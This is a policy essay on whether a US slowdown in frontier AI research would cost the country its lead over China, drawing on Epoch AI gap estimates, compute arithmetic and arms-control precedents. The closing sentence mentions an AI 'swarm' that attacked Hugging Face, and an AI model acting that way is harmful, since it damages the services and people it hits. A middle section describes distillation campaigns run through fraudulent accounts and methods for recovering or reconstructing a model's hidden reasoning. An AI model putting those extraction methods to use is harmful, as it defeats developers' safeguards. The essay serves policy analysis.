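Biologists had more success in the 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

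Like the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", these scientists understood the technology and asked for restraint in their own field. The Asilomar rules resemble Amodei's thresholds, because both allow work to continue when safeguards match the danger. But the biologists were competing mainly for discoveries and reputation, and the modern biotechnology industry had barely begun. They could pause for a few months without breaking contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their experiments also didn't make later experiments faster, whereas AI research may speed up further AI research.

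More recently, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They extended it to about a year while governments worked out rules. A short voluntary pause can therefore become a longer one, at least when a small group does the work and public agencies pay for much of it.

Aviation is a closer match commercially, and Lehane cites it as a precedent for rivals working together on safety. Airlines share information about accidents and near misses while competing for passengers. But they don't have to agree on when to stop flying a dangerous aircraft, or trust each other to stop, because a regulator can ground it for all of them at once. Regulators around the world did this with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

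## If the leaders slow down, how soon do rivals catch up?

American regulators can block an American model but have no power over a Chinese one. A developer can therefore stop for roughly as long as its lead before a rival overtakes it.

How soon rivals catch up depends on who slows down. A company that stops alone has only as long as its lead over the next American company, while a law that stopped every American company would give them as long as the country's lead over China.

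### How long the leads are

| Lead | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One American frontier developer over the next | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei's judgement |
| American over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's judgement |
| American over Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, from test scores and public release dates |
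| American over Chinese models, counting unreleased ones | About 9 months | ChinaTalk, adding 2 months to Epoch's average |
| Closed over open-weight models, which anyone can download | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, from test scores |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The frontier had reached that score eight months earlier, on 31 March, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from about 141 to 147, so the gap could be anywhere from seven and a half to eleven and a half months.

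*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap. A company deciding how long it can pause without losing its lead needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long its rival will take to reach today's frontier. This can be much longer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models are four months behind but 8 points lower on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the followers would need about seven months to gain 8 points. The two gaps differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big release, a follower may nearly match the best model of four months ago and still be far below the new one.

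Epoch's average for China may also be out of date. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so the Chinese lag this year may have been closer to four months than seven. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

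### Spending a lead

A six-week halt to all research uses up half of a three-month lead if rivals continue unchanged, and less if they slow down too. The table shows how long a developer with a three-month lead could hold back before a rival caught up.

| Rival's speed, compared with before | Leader stops completely | Leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 6 months |
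| Three-quarters | 4 months | 12 months |
| Half | 6 months | No limit |

A rival's response therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, especially when the leader slows down without stopping.

In a takeoff, a three-month lead means a much larger gap in capability. At 14 points a year, three months of progress is 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If progress were five times faster, it would be 17.5 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But if the leader stopped, a rival following the same path would still catch up in about three months.

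AI might help the leader get more safety work done in those months. If it made all safety research five times faster, three months would yield 15 months' worth of work. That would fall to about five months' worth if only half of the work sped up that much. The researchers would also have more to do, because they would be studying a model much further beyond anything they understood.

Misjudging the lead would also be more dangerous, because stopping for a month too long would put a company behind by five months of progress at today's pace.

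### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. The best-known form is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe a campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. ChinaTalk reports that a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

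Developers have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1%.

These defences have gaps, though. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Even when a coding model's reasoning is hidden, customers can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can check whether the finished code works. AI research is largely software work, so Chinese companies may find it easiest to copy the skills that matter most for a takeoff.

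Followers save money in other ways. They can read about a method, or hear about it from a researcher willing to talk, after someone else has paid for the failed experiments. They can also buy specialised training data and tasks more cheaply a few months after the leaders did.

A rival that stole the leading model's weights would catch up immediately, though it would still need chips to run the model widely. A company that finishes a stronger model and keeps it internal runs the risk of theft for as long as it waits, whereas postponing the training run leaves no new model to steal.

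### The case that a slowdown costs less than it seems

ChinaTalk disputes the common assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and overtake them. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

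A rough calculation also gives 13 months. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms then reaches any given level about 13 months after the leader. If Chinese companies had to find all their own algorithms with far fewer experiments, they would be further behind.

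If every American company halted its capability research and Chinese companies continued unchanged, the Chinese companies would catch up in six or seven months. But copying can't take them past the best American model. For that they would have to rely on their own research, which on these figures is about 13 months behind, so the halt could last about a year before China took the lead. If copying also makes Chinese companies better at their own research, they would take the lead somewhat sooner.

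Cutting the compute used for capability research would use up less of the lead than halting the research. American companies that cut capability research from 64% of their compute to 15%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would still have 3.75 times as much compute for it as Chinese companies that changed nothing. By the same rough calculation, that advantage is worth about six months, before accounting for any copying. The slowdown formula for compute caps implies that the American companies would progress about 2.8 times as fast as a Chinese rival at the same level of capability. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

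Longer testing before release could even widen the lead. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from. But the best Chinese models on sale might then match the best American ones, and politicians could easily conclude that China had caught up when the gap, counting unreleased models, was as large as ever.

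### How well the argument holds up

ChinaTalk's figures aren't fully consistent. If China is about nine months behind when unreleased models are counted, and the difference in chips is worth 13 months, then copying makes up only about four of those 13 months. The American lead would be larger than it looks, but a halt would slow Chinese companies less than ChinaTalk expects.

The estimate for distillation also rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model. *America First*, an essay that also expects Chinese companies to slow down if American ones do, admits that its evidence for this link is mostly a few tweets. The essay points out that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, so they should find more new methods. It adds that China's best ideas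 spread to American companies too.

The 16-fold advantage could shrink. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the Trump administration has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But Chinese chip makers are unlikely to close the gap soon. The Decoder cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

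A national chip shortage also might not stop one important project. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls burden a whole industry more than any single training run. If Beijing thought an American slowdown gave it a chance to win, it could direct scarce chips to its best developer, leaving fewer for everyone else.

The evidence suggests that if the whole American industry slowed down for a few months, it would probably keep its lead, and it might keep it even if it slowed down for a year. Lifland thinks safety needs a slowdown of many years, but the industry would almost certainly lose its lead in that time unless China slowed down too.

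### What China might do

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare, government and other fields, and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, Beijing may not be very interested in racing towards superintelligence, and an American slowdown would be less risky than it sounds. But Beijing's goals could change if officials came to see superintelligence as decisive, and some Chinese companies already want to build it.

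The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe. Cutting off its chips doesn't make it stop, though chip controls could still slow the sprint. On this view, American officials should put more effort into convincing Beijing that the danger is real.

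American fears may be harder to change than Chinese plans. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many signs of Chinese strength have little bearing on frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Most Chinese-origin AI researchers in the US have also stayed. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

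If no lead ever feels large enough, getting further ahead won't make the leader slow down. A government that wanted to avoid this could decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to give up, and for what purpose.

### Four policies towards China

Amodei wants American companies to slow down while the government keeps the country's lead as large as possible. He would block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely. The Indian Express reports that he also wants stronger protection against distillation and model theft. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic said that stricter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought would also help talks with Chinese experts on safety. A clear lead could help because a government has more reason to agree to end a race it is losing.

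But the same controls can make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the plan within two days. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the contest as beyond question. Anthropic's paper considered two futures for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China keeps pace and authoritarian states shape AI.

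Lifland proposes a pause in AI research partly to show China that the US is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he writes, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means. But the pause would use up the American lead during the talks. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which capped American and Soviet missiles, took two and a half years to negotiate. An AI deal would have to come much faster, or China would have to pause during the talks too.

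The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building it until they can do so safely. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to check that members complied. People could keep using today's AI. If the agreement worked, no country would need a lead, so researchers could spend decades on alignment. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and better algorithms would make the limits on training less effective over time.

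President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, think the US has to win the AI race. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that the broader worry is that a slowdown on one side would change the balance of power. The argument against slowing down is strongest if takeoff is fast, because a country that fell a few months behind might never recover, and if aligning AI turns out to be fairly easy, because the delay would then achieve little. Estimates of the lead are also uncertain enough that a country could slow down for longer than its lead allows.

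This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but not against every safety rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the American bills most discussed in 2025 mainly required large companies to disclose information, such as the rules their models follow. Disclosure requirements like these would barely reduce a lead based on a large advantage in chips.

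### Reassuring a rival

A large lead could itself be dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if a rival believed American AI would soon threaten its survival, it might attack first, even if AI could never give the US that much power. The rival might see a threat from the US even though private companies build the technology. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

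Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean not using powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival, rather than slowing down. They want the US to convince its rivals that it would show this restraint, and they see two main obstacles. First, if AI made the US overwhelmingly strong, the penalty for breaking its word might look trivial compared with the gains. Second, even a sincere promise from today's leaders is weak evidence of what their successors would want, or what the same leaders would want once they had that much power.

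Public promises by the US would help somewhat, because breaking them would damage its reputation. Measures that made an attack difficult or impossible would be more convincing, but some of them depend on technology that doesn't exist. Reassuring rivals is easier if they doubt that AI can deliver such power, or expect to catch up later, because the US then only has to make war look worse than waiting. Pacing could help by giving diplomats more time before any sudden shift in power. A policy of maximizing the lead could have the opposite effect.

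### What the two countries can agree on

Amodei's plan for cooperation with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cites SALT as a model. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

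A treaty limiting computing power would be easier to verify than one limiting the speed of research, because inspectors can count chips if both countries let them in.

The two governments have started with much smaller steps. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Amodei welcomed both steps. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the first US–China AI dialogue two years earlier, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other dispute between them, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

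The incident channel could still make Chinese officials less willing to race ahead while the US slowed down. If American officials used it to share what they knew about a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have better evidence of how such systems fail.
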